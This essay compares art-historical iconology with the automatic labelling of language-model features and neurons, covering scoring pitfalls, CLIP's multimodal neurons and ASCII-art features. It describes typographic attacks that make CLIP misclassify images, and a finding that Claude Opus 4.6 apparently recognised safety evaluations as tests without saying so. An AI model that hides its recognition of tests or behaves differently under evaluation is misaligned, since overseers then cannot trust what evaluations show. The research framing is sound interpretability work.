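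De Jongh's method has better textual support than the reading of the Arnolfini dog, because his sources were popular, local and of the right date. Hall notes that nothing comparable exists for the fifteenth century. But an emblem's motto indicates which of an object's many associations to use, and most paintings have no motto. De Jongh knew this, so when he wrote about pearls as signs of both virtue and vice, he looked for other details in the same picture to decide between them. Alpers was right that many details need no such explanation, but her argument is about the culture as a whole, and whether a particular painter made a joke about a bird has to be decided case by case.

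### Pictures turned into texts

The French philosopher and art historian Georges Didi-Huberman objected to iconology itself. In *Devant l'image* (1990), translated into English as *Confronting Images*, he argued that it turns what we see into something to be read, so that iconologists succeed with whatever has a name and a source and overlook the rest. In Fra Angelico's fresco of the Annunciation in a cell of the convent of San Marco in Florence, an iconographer can quickly identify the angel and the Virgin from the Gospel of Luke, but has no source to consult for the expanse of white wall between them, which is the most striking thing in the fresco.

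Holly (2021), in *Iconology's Shadow*, connects the alternative, which Didi-Huberman calls a way of "not-knowing", with older philosophers who put the experience of a work before its analysis. One of them, Hans-Georg Gadamer, thought it naive to begin by asking what a picture represents. Panofsky had already addressed this concern, writing that historical research is "blind and empty" if the researcher does not also respond to the work as art, and that the response is often misguided without the research. Holly leaves the dispute unresolved.

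A Danish example suggests why the research is hard to give up. On a twelfth-century font at Sønder Broby, a man swings an axe at a stylised plant while a beast devours him. Andersson describes a conference talk whose speakers rejected the usual explanation of such carvings from Christian legends. They suggested that parishioners might have thought instead of the harsh penalties for felling trees without permission in the medieval law of Scania. The speakers wanted to free the image from texts, but they replaced a religious text with a legal one. Typical iconographers need sources to choose among the meanings that people can see in an image. Andersson does not think they believe an image loses all meaning without its source.

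Didi-Huberman's criticism still applies to the Arnolfini literature, much of which is about objects that one can list. The fifteenth-century humanist Bartolomeo Fazio described a mirror in another van Eyck painting, now lost. He admired how accurately it reflected things and said nothing about its symbolism.

### Four errors

The disputes over this picture and its successors illustrate four errors that people can make with any label, whether it names a painted dog or a neural network feature.

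Interpreters read from a dictionary when they take a meaning that a form has in some places and assign it wherever the form occurs. The method seems rigorous because the form usually does have that meaning somewhere. Hall complains that scholars now treat almost any dog that accompanies a woman as a symbol of marital fidelity. The remedy is to collect cases where the form appears without the meaning and find out how common they are.

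Interpreters find it harder to notice circular confirmation in their own arguments. Panofsky cites the candle as proof that the room is a nuptial chamber, then uses the chamber's sacredness to suggest hidden meaning in everything else. Each new symbol appears to strengthen the case for a wedding, but an interpreter who had not assumed a wedding would have found few of them. Panofsky's general defence of circular reasoning is that single works and the historical series correct each other, which requires some observation that could contradict the theory. The man's use of his left hand was such an observation in this picture, and Panofsky explained it away.

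Others have ignored the genre. In the 1850s the French critic Louis Viardot decided that the man was reading the woman's palm to learn the future of her unborn child. That reading might suit a comic scene of fortune-telling, but a wealthy couple would be unlikely to order such a scene as their portrait. Viardot would have seen this if he had first asked what portraits like this one were for.

The last error is to find a meaning that no evidence could rule out. Van Eyck also painted a naked woman at her bath with a very similar little dog, in a picture now known from copies. Panofsky wrote that the dog in that picture obviously has nothing to do with marital faith, and suggested that it might stand for animality. He added that the dog "fits" both pictures whether one regards it as a symbol or as an ordinary detail. Margaret Koster has since argued that the woman in the double portrait was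 already dead and that the dog is a guide to the afterlife, a reading that TheCollector's *The Arnolfini Portrait* summarises. If the dog can mean faith, lust, death or nothing, it can't count as evidence against any theory. Panofsky's reading of the mirror was mistaken, but it was a better kind of claim because historians could check whether people in 1434 already used a mirror as an emblem of the Virgin's purity, as his reading implied.

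## The coffee feature that fired on coffins: how automatic labels are made and scored

An interpretability team may have millions of features to label, too many to give each one the attention historians have given the furniture in van Eyck's room over ninety years of debate. The team therefore usually has a language model write the labels and a further automatic step score them. A label can get a high score and still be wrong. In a language model made by Meta, for example, a feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on the word "coffin".

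### How a language model writes a label

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a feature has some level of activation on each token. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure that later work has built on. They used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller OpenAI model. They gave GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron, and it wrote a short explanation of what the neuron seemed to respond to. According to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, each passage was formatted as a list of tokens, one per line, each followed by the neuron's activation on it.

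Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAE features. Their version has five steps:

1. Run the language model on about ten million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, choose 40 passages in which it is active. Each passage is 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed.
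3. Ask another language model (here Llama 3.1 70B) what the passages have in common. Its answer is the label.
4. Give the label to a scoring model together with a fresh set of passages, and have it predict which of them activate the feature.
5. Compare the predictions with the feature's real activity.

The choice of passages in the second step affects the label. A labelling model shown only the strongest examples tends to write a concise, specific label that fits them but misses the weaker ones, while one shown examples from the whole range of activity may write a label too broad to mean much. Paulo and colleagues also expected their method, which uses passages of 32 tokens (roughly two dozen words), to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text. Short passages are a particular problem for contextual meaning, since the sentence that makes a remark ironic may be a page away.

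The instructions given to the labelling model can determine in advance which level of meaning a label describes. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked the model for the general pattern in a set of passages, such as a topic, style or intent, and told it not to search for a trigger token. They did this because they were comparing SAEs that encode whole passages with SAEs that encode single tokens. But a model that follows those instructions will describe a feature for the word "grief" as a feature for passages about grief.

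### What the score measures

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. They gave GPT-4 a label and a passage, and it predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. OpenAI's summary of the work reports that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, more than 1,000 had a label that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting.

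Simulation is expensive, and an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so Paulo and colleagues replaced it with simpler yes-or-no tasks. In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and decides which of them activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A label that names the right words but omits the contexts in which they activate the feature can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so a gap between the two scores may indicate this flaw. EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with these methods at about $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

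An example from Paulo and colleagues shows how easy the task can be. One feature is active in phrases such as "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its label describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with a sense of returning. The other passages include one about frozen pizzas and snacks. Almost any label about going back would separate the two groups of passages, whether the feature tracks a few words or the idea of return.

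OpenAI acknowledged that its labels describe a correlation between a neuron and some text, so even a label with a high score could fail on a different kind of text. They also don't describe what the neuron does for the model. A neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences.

### Convincing examples, unreliable labels

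Researchers at Google had already found a problem with inferring a neuron's meaning from the examples that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a widely used language model. One example was neuron 221 in its last layer. When they ran the model on questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated this neuron most were about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and opened with a date. On novels, they described characters pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Each set would have supported a confident label, but the three labels would have been unrelated.

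Bolukbasi and colleagues then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for a neuron, 82% of the sets of top sentences for an arbitrary direction in the model's activation space, and only 14% of the sets drawn at random. The researchers' explanation is that the model places similar sentences close together and that each collection of text occupies its own small region of the space, so the far end of any direction within one region will contain similar sentences. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has any general meaning.

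Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the labels from OpenAI's project. They took 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they generated sentences containing words or phrases that the label covered, and searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the phrases their labels covered, and the labels covered only half of the phrases that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday. Within this group, labels with higher scores were no better, so the score did not help in choosing among them. A weak relationship is unsurprising, since all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

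Huang and colleagues also explained how a bad label can score so well. OpenAI calculated each score from ten passages, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but the score can reveal the error only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five will is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

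Their other test checked whether the neurons affect the model's output. A model can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly, and if a neuron carries the year, copying in its activity from a prompt about another year should change the answer. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons had the effects their labels implied. This may be due to how the network uses neurons rather than to errors in the labels. If the network spreads a year over many neurons, changing one of them will do little even when its label is right.

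What the test text contains can determine which label is chosen. Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, created artificial features, so they knew the correct labels beforehand. Their program adjusted a one-token label step by step until a language model could use it to predict where the feature was active. For a feature active only on mammals, the program produced "animal", because the text contained few other animals and the broader word barely reduced accuracy. After they added more animals that weren't mammals, such as birds and frogs, it produced "mamm", the first part of "mammal".

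### The Golden Gate Bridge and a cup of coffee

Most of that early criticism concerned neurons, and researchers hoped that SAE features would be easier to label. In a prominent demonstration, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) described SAEs trained on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Its examples included features for the Golden Gate Bridge, transit infrastructure, errors in computer code and "sycophantic praise". It reported that many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and in images as well as text. To steer the model, the researchers raised the transit infrastructure feature to five times its normal maximum. When they then asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the answer changed from walking to walking across a bridge.

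Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce these results. They had no access to Claude's internals, so they used the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They worked with a public set of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers, each with 32,768 features. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels.

Ronge and colleagues wanted a feature as clear-cut as the Golden Gate Bridge and chose one in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". In a passage about a busy café, it was active on "coffee", "espresso" and related words, but not on some specialist terms such as "portafilter" and "ristretto". It was also active on German and Japanese translations of the passage. The Japanese result is stronger evidence because the Japanese text shares no letters with the English, while the German still contains "Espresso"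 and "Cappuccino". Steering also worked, since the unmodified model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita but completed it with coffee when the feature was strengthened.

They also wrote sixteen sentences in four grades of relevance to coffee, using Anthropic's scale. The sentences ranged from quantum physics to a creamy cappuccino in a busy coffeehouse, and the feature's activity rose with each grade. But the more relevant sentences also contain more coffee words. All of the most relevant ones name coffee or a coffee drink and none of the irrelevant ones do, so a feature that responds only to a list of coffee words could have produced the same result.

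The coffin feature is a different one, in layer 29, labeled "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues found that it was active on both "coffee shop" and "coffin", and concluded that it responds to the letters "coff". These letters are no more than a cue for coffee. Steering supports their conclusion. When the model had to continue a sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the", it wrote "coffin". With the feature strongly suppressed, it wrote "casket", which refers to the same object but doesn't begin with "coff".

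The labelling model could detect that a feature fired on both coffee and coffins. Ronge and colleagues list every label that mentions coffee, and one for a feature in layer 1 reads "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". Perhaps the examples for the layer 29 feature happened to include coffee but no coffins, since people write about coffee far more often. In that case the label was a fair summary of the examples o4-mini received.

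A feature labelled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" had a similar fault. It was active on words such as "morsel" and "morals". Strengthening it changed the completion of "A country in North Africa is called" from Algeria to Morocco, which on its own would have seemed to confirm the label. But it also changed the completion of "My day starts" to a story that repeatedly mentioned mornings and never mentioned Morocco. A steering experiment can mislead in the same way as a set of examples if every prompt suits the label.

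### Fragile steering and five kinds of coffee

Steering was also hard to control. A feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms" changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at a strength of 5 but hot tea at 6, and by 8 the grammar had begun to break down. One labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at every strength the researchers tried. Steering worked best in the middle layers, while it tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

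Layer 18 alone has five features with labels about coffee. One is the well-behaved feature described above, and the others are supposed to concern drinks (particularly wine and coffee), coffee-related experiences, cafés and coffee culture, and the cultural significance of coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "Barista" and "Latte art" for café culture, and measured all five features on all fifty terms. If the labels marked real differences, the feature with the matching label should have responded most strongly to each group of terms. This happened in only two of the five groups.

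This test disadvantaged features that need a context. The feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was not active on the word "coffee" alone. It was active on words that followed phrases such as "cup of" or "drank", and it also responded to a cup of poison. A label such as "something that someone drinks" would fit those examples better, and no one could have inferred it from a list of isolated terms. The feature's weak response to the fifty terms is evidence against its label, but does not show that the feature is redundant.

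Ronge and colleagues are careful not to claim too much from their examples. They picked the features by hand and do not estimate how common the failures are. The version of Llama 3.1 they used is small, its SAEs have about a thousandth as many features per layer as Anthropic's largest, and a different language model wrote the labels, so the coffin feature is not evidence that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is mislabelled. The fault may lie in the label, the SAE, or both. The replication does establish that a reader cannot tell from the labels alone which features behave well. Three features in different layers had exactly the same label, "references to coffee", but responded differently to the same text.

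### How a word detector scores 94%

One of the successes in the replication was a feature labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness". It was active on "regret", "grief" and "sorrow" in a short test passage, and steering with it produced gloomy stories. The steered model continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with the day the narrator lost their sight, so the feature's effect goes beyond adding sad words. The evidence about what activates it is weaker, because every sentence of the test passage contains a word for sorrow or remorse.

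An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a researcher collects 500 passages about grief and 500 about other things. People who write about grief usually name it, so 450 of the grief passages contain a word such as "grief" or "mourning". Ten of the other passages do too, perhaps in a song title. The researcher also builds a crossed test, in which the word and the subject vary independently.

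| | Ordinary sample, with a grief word | Ordinary sample, without one | Crossed test, with a grief word | Crossed test, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About grief | 450 | 50 | 250 | 250 |
| About something else | 10 | 490 | 250 | 250 |

In the ordinary sample, a feature that detects only the words is active on 450 of the 500 grief passages (90%) and inactive on 490 of the 500 others (98%). Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is 94%. On the crossed test, the same feature is active on half of the grief passages and half of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A feature that tracked the subject perfectly would score 100% on both.

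Automatic scoring usually groups passages by whether the feature is active instead of by subject, but this makes little difference to the score. The word detector is active on 460 passages, of which 450 are about grief, and inactive on 540, of which 490 are not about grief. A scoring model that used the label "passages about grief" would correctly classify 98% of the first group and 91% of the second, which again averages to 94%. The label "contains a grief word" would have scored 100%, but someone would have to propose it and score it on the same passages to find that out.

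Only 60 of the 1,000 ordinary passages separate the word from the subject. Fifty are about grief but lack the word, and ten contain the word but are about something else. If a researcher draws five passages from each half of the sample, the chance of drawing none of these 60 is 0.9⁵ × 0.98⁵, or about 53%, and the word detector then gets a perfect score. In a larger sample of the same kind, its score would settle at 94%, which most people would still take as good support for the label "grief".

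### A census of features

Hand-picked examples like the coffin feature cannot show how many features track more than surface patterns. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the number in Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. They trained several SAEs, each with 65,536 features, on the same billion tokens and drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE. For every feature, a judge read ten passages that strongly activated it, each from a different document. The feature passed if at least six of the ten shared a stable concept or function and no single surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, a name or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them.

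In a standard SAE, 17.2% of the features passed. The best result, 34.8%, came from an SAE that Wang and colleagues trained to rebuild the average of the model's activations over a span of 32 to 512 tokens. Averaging tends to dilute details that matter for only one token, while preserving a subject that runs through the span. The features of this SAE also did much better at recognising backtracking in reasoning from which the researchers had removed words such as "wait". With samples of 1,000, chance can account for two or three percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the difference between the two SAEs in this judge's scores.

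The judge, a language model called DeepSeek V4 Flash, was not told which SAE each feature came from. This guards against bias towards a particular SAE, but the percentages still depend on how well the judge detects surface rules. Its instructions are also more lenient than they first appear. They allowed related words to accompany a concept, and disqualified a feature only if a single surface rule was enough to explain it. A feature that responds only to "grief", "mourning", "bereaved" and a dozen similar words could well pass. The judge received only passages on which the feature was active, so it could not detect grief passages that the feature missed.

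The figure of 17.2% doesn't mean that the other features are all word detectors, since a feature could also fail because the judge found no reusable pattern in its examples. The census is best read as a comparison between SAEs under one fixed rule, though it also gives some idea of how unrepresentative a gallery of attractive features might be.

### Labels from effects, weights and counterexamples

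One response to these problems is to label a feature by what it does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model produce words to do with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. To score a label of this kind, they have the model write a continuation of each prompt twice, once normally and once while they steer with the feature. A scoring model then estimates how probable the label is, given each continuation. If z is the label, the score is the average of

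log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | normal text)

over many prompts. A positive score means that the steered text makes the label more plausible. Very strong steering can force the model to repeat a single word, which would be easy to label and not very informative, so Paulo and colleagues compare features only at equal strength. Their measure of strength is how far the steering shifts the model's probabilities for the next token.

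A feature's effects are worth measuring separately from its triggers. Ronge and colleagues cite a footnote in Anthropic's 2024 work, which says that a feature's level of activity predicts its influence on the output much less well than an estimate based on the influence itself does. But an effect can be as superficial as a trigger. Suppressing the coffin feature removes a string of letters, and a scorer would discover this only if some of the prompts were about funerals.

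Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe a feature without using example passages, by comparing the numbers the SAE has learned for it with the model's own tables of tokens. The weights that switch the feature on indicate which input tokens it responds to, and its direction indicates which output tokens it makes more likely. They check the output predictions by removing the feature while the model runs. In 88 to 100% of the pairs they tested, depending on the layer and model, this changed the score of the predicted token more than removing a comparison feature did.

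This is better causal evidence than a list of examples, but it is evidence about tokens. Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if its top ten tokens resemble one another in spelling and in the model's internal representation, and if its influence is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two of Google's Gemma models passed on the output side. One of them promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen", which looks like a concept. Another promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh", so a feature for "coff" could pass too.

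Revision by counterexample addresses the problem with the grief words more directly. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate cases that might contradict a label, measured the neuron's activity on them, and had GPT-4 revise the label. This raised the scores. Schulz and Fallows similarly propose that their own method sample cases the current label gets wrong as often as cases it gets right. How well either approach works depends on which counterexamples come up. A model looking for exceptions to "references to coffee" will readily generate examples about tea, but a feature for "coff" would not fire on those, so they would not show that the label is wrong. Examples about coffins would, but the model will generate them only if it considers spelling.

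### Descriptions that fill a paragraph

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders replace the short label with several sentences, and describe everything a model represents at one token instead of a single feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build each one from two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation h, inserted where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and produces ĥ, an estimate of the original activation. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖². An SAE is also trained to reconstruct activations, but it does so from a list of feature strengths instead of English text.

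That aim does not require the description to be true, or even readable. Without preparation the first model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to read a text and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it, and they acknowledge that this introduces biases of unknown size. After full training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced that share only slightly, so the two models do not seem to be using a private code.

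Some causal evidence also supports the descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though the steering succeeded only about half the time and some verses were garbled.

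The descriptions are often wrong about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these errors confabulations, and found that they occur at a substantial rate that does not fall with further training. One description of a text about Korean historical records was right about the general subject but wrong that the text mentioned a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Across many texts, statements about themes were true more often than statements about names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and repetitions. This is a sensible way to learn about a text's contents, which anyone can check by reading the text, but the researchers did not measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's own reasoning.

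Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to approach such claims indirectly. In some safety tests, the descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised the situation as a test, although it had not written so. On ten of sixteen evaluations, the descriptions indicated this recognition in more than 5% of the transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Among 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work, the descriptions indicated it in two, both of which were about designing evaluations. "This is a test" is a claim about context, since a prompt can be a test without containing the word. The researchers then had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. In every case the descriptions mentioned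 testing less often or equally often, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This result fits the idea that the descriptions track whether the model thinks it is being tested. It also fits the simpler explanation that they track whether the prompt looks like an exam question, because the rewriting removed that look along with the reason to suspect a test.

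## The Spider-Man neuron and the eye feature: one unit for words, photographs and drawings

The coffin feature responded to the four letters that "coffee" and "coffin" share. A photograph, a cartoon and a written name share no letters or shapes, so a feature that responds to all three can't be detecting a single cue, though it might be detecting a separate cue for each medium. Researchers have described such features first in a model that processes images and later in language models given drawings as text.

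### Photographs, drawings and names

In 2005 the neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported that single neurons in the human brain respond to particular people. One fired for photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and for her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described artificial neurons that behave in much the same way in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

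CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector. If u is the vector for an image and t the vector for a caption, CLIP scores the match as u·t divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Training on images from the internet raises this score for an image and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each possible category and picks the category whose caption scores highest. Goh and colleagues looked for neurons in the image network, so any that respond to a word are responding to a picture of the word.

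The best-known example from Goh and colleagues is neuron 244 in the second-to-last layer of one CLIP model. It fires for photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, and the written word "spider". It also fires for real spiders, spider-themed icons, and heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. For comparison, Goh and colleagues show a face neuron in an older image network that responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them or to text.

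Goh and colleagues examined neurons in three ways. They generated images that activated a neuron as strongly as possible, searched a large dataset for the real images that activated it most, and tested which English words it responded to when the words were shown as pictures. Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT that the strongest examples can suggest a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. For a few neurons, Goh and colleagues also studied weaker activations. They collected about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees, and a person sorted these into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated it. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to associates such as Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues point out that this method shows how often strong activation means Trump,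 but not how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses.

They also judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer to be interpretable, so the Spider-Man neuron is not unusual in that respect. But they advised against the term "concept neuron", because it might lead people to read too much into these units, and preferred to compare them with topics. For example, a neuron for Barack Obama also fires, though more weakly, for Michelle Obama, and a neuron for mornings also fires for breakfast.

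"Topic" suits the Spider-Man neuron well. People have to learn that the red and blue costume belongs to Peter Parker, so the neuron does group some things by convention. But it also responds to spiders, and a spider in a garden does not stand for Spider-Man, just as a cartwheel does not stand for Saint Catherine. The link may come from spelling, since the character's name contains the word "spider". Goh and colleagues found other neurons that seem to join unrelated things through their names, including one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip, and another for actors and velociraptors. They could not rule out coincidence, but these groupings resemble that of coffee and coffins.

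### An apple with "iPod" written on it

Because these neurons react so strongly to text, Goh and colleagues tested whether handwriting could make CLIP misclassify objects. They put misleading labels on several household items, and the classification often changed. In the most famous example, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when a piece of paper reading "iPod" was taped to it. According to Gizmodo, CLIP was more confident in this answer than in its classification of the unlabelled apple.

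To measure the effect of such typographic attacks, the researchers wrote a word eight times over a photograph, always in the same places. When they wrote "iPod" over a picture of a meerkat, the model assigned a probability of 95.5% to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat". When they wrote "pizza" over a picture of a chihuahua, the top answer changed from "Chihuahua" at 17.5% to "pizza" at 83.7%. They then tested several attacks, each on 1,000 photographs.

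| Text written on the photograph | Answer the attack aimed for | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The writing changed only about 7 to 8% of the pixels. The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so these rates may not hold for an arbitrary word.

A simple detector of written words could explain the iPod and pizza results, where the text on the picture is also the name of the category, but not the results for "meow" and "$$$", which do not appear in the names "Siamese cat" and "piggy bank". In these cases the text leads CLIP to the answer by association. OpenAI connected the second case with a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$", and found that forcing the neuron to fire could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. So there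 is good evidence that CLIP represents something shared between pictures and words, and this shared representation also makes the attack possible. The label "iPod" fails as a claim about what is in the photograph, because the written word is enough to produce it.

The attack works like half of a crossed test, with the word present and the object absent. This combination is rare in ordinary photographs. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest that the confusion arises because packets, signs and labels usually carry the name of what they are attached to. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* attributes it to captions that repeat the words visible in a picture instead of describing what the picture shows. In both explanations, the word and the object occur together in training, like the dumbbell and the weightlifter's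 arm.

### Reading and seeing

Whether CLIP has a shared concept or a word detector depends partly on its internal directions, which Materzyńska and colleagues tested in several steps. They first left out the text network and compared pictures of written words with photographs. A picture of the word "playground" should be closer to photographs of playgrounds than to photographs of other scenes. This method classified 15.6% of photographs correctly in a set of scenes and 10.6% in a set of objects, compared with less than 1% for guessing. With its text network used in the normal way, CLIP scored 37% and 57% on the same sets. A written word and the thing it names therefore resemble each other in the image network, but not very closely.

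They also gave CLIP pictures of nonsense strings such as "vfnpcd". It picked out the matching typed string from 20,000 possibilities 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. Nonsense strings have no meaning, so CLIP must be able to recognise the letters themselves.

Next they trained two projections, each of which keeps some directions in CLIP's activation space and discards the rest. The first kept 64 of 512 dimensions and matched 92% of pictured words with their typed forms, but recognised only 0.2% of objects. The second kept 256 dimensions and matched about 1% of the words, but recognised 50% of the objects, compared with 57% for the original CLIP. It also raised accuracy from 33% to 41% on photographs with a stray word added. CLIP therefore can't store the sight of an apple and the word "apple" in exactly the same way, because then no projection could keep one and remove the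 other.

Many versions of CLIP divide an image into patches and use components called attention heads to gather information from them in a summary position. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) later trained probes on that summary at every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. They then switched off the contribution of selected heads that attend unusually strongly to text, never more than about a tenth of the total. Accuracy on photographs with misleading words rose by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than one point.

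Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, studied the heads with a relative of the SAE that learns a separate set of features for each head. Features in some heads, which they call "semantic", grouped pictures that look alike, such as Siamese cats. Features in other heads, which they call "lexical", grouped pictures that had nothing in common except similar writing, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Turning the lexical heads away from the image patches improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9%, again with a loss of at most about 1% on ordinary images. In the terms used here, the semantic heads deal mostly with surface meaning, since recognising a Siamese cat takes no knowledge of symbols. The lexical heads work at a level below surface meaning, because "Tamron" and "Tabor" are alike only in their letters.

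The evidence suggests that CLIP has both a word detector and a shared representation. A fairly small set of components detects writing, and their output influences the same answer as the sight of the object does. None of these three studies traced this route to the Spider-Man neuron, which belongs to an earlier version of CLIP without attention heads in most of its layers.

### Eyes made of keyboard characters

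Anthropic had already reported that features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge respond to images as well as text. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar asked whether a language model also recognises things in pictures made of text. They used ASCII art, which arranges keyboard characters into a picture, such as two @ signs for eyes, and SVG, a code for drawings in which one line might specify a circle's centre, radius and colour.

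The researchers had Claude generate smiley faces in ASCII and SVG, and deleted every comment or description, including any that might identify the face or its parts. They recorded which SAE features were active in a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature was active on the eyes in both the ASCII face and the SVG code, and on prose about eyes in several languages.

A single @ sign did not activate the feature. In ASCII art, it activated only after the top of a head had been drawn, though an underscore and a few slashes for the forehead were enough. In SVG, the circle for the face had to come before the smaller circles for the eyes. When the researchers moved the eyes to the top of the file, the activity disappeared, even though the rest of the face was complete and coloured yellow. A person could still recognise the eyes in the finished drawing, but a language model processes text in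 order, so its activity at any point can depend only on what came earlier, and nothing before a small black circle at the top of the file identifies it as an eye.

The researchers found similar features in a base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a more elaborate SVG drawing of a dog. Features for eyes, mouth and nose responded to the corresponding parts of the dog and also to the ASCII face. Changing surface details such as colour or radius made little difference. For the simple faces, however, they report that the eye feature was sensitive to the colour of the circles, the number of characters in each line and the size of the drawing. They give no measurements, so it is unclear how far these findings conflict.

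Moving parts of the dog produced more informative errors. When the researchers rearranged the four lines of code for the eyes, only the circle they had moved to the top of the file lost activity. The others stayed active because they still came after the dog's torso. The ears and nose also activated the eye feature, perhaps because they could have turned out to be eyes. In a second dog, drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes in the code and activated no nose feature until the researchers moved it after the eyes.

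The most interesting error involved the feature for mouths and lips. In the original drawing, it was most active on the left jowl, one of the curves that form the mouth. It also responded briefly at the start of the tail, but stopped when the code gave the tail's shape. After the researchers moved the mouth and tail away from the eyes, the feature was most active on the dog's collar, a rounded red rectangle, and stayed active through to the bell. Perhaps the collar looked like a mouth from another drawing, or perhaps it came where a mouth usually comes in the code. The researchers leave this open, but they could have tested it by making the collar green and square without moving it.

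### An eye is still an ordinary object

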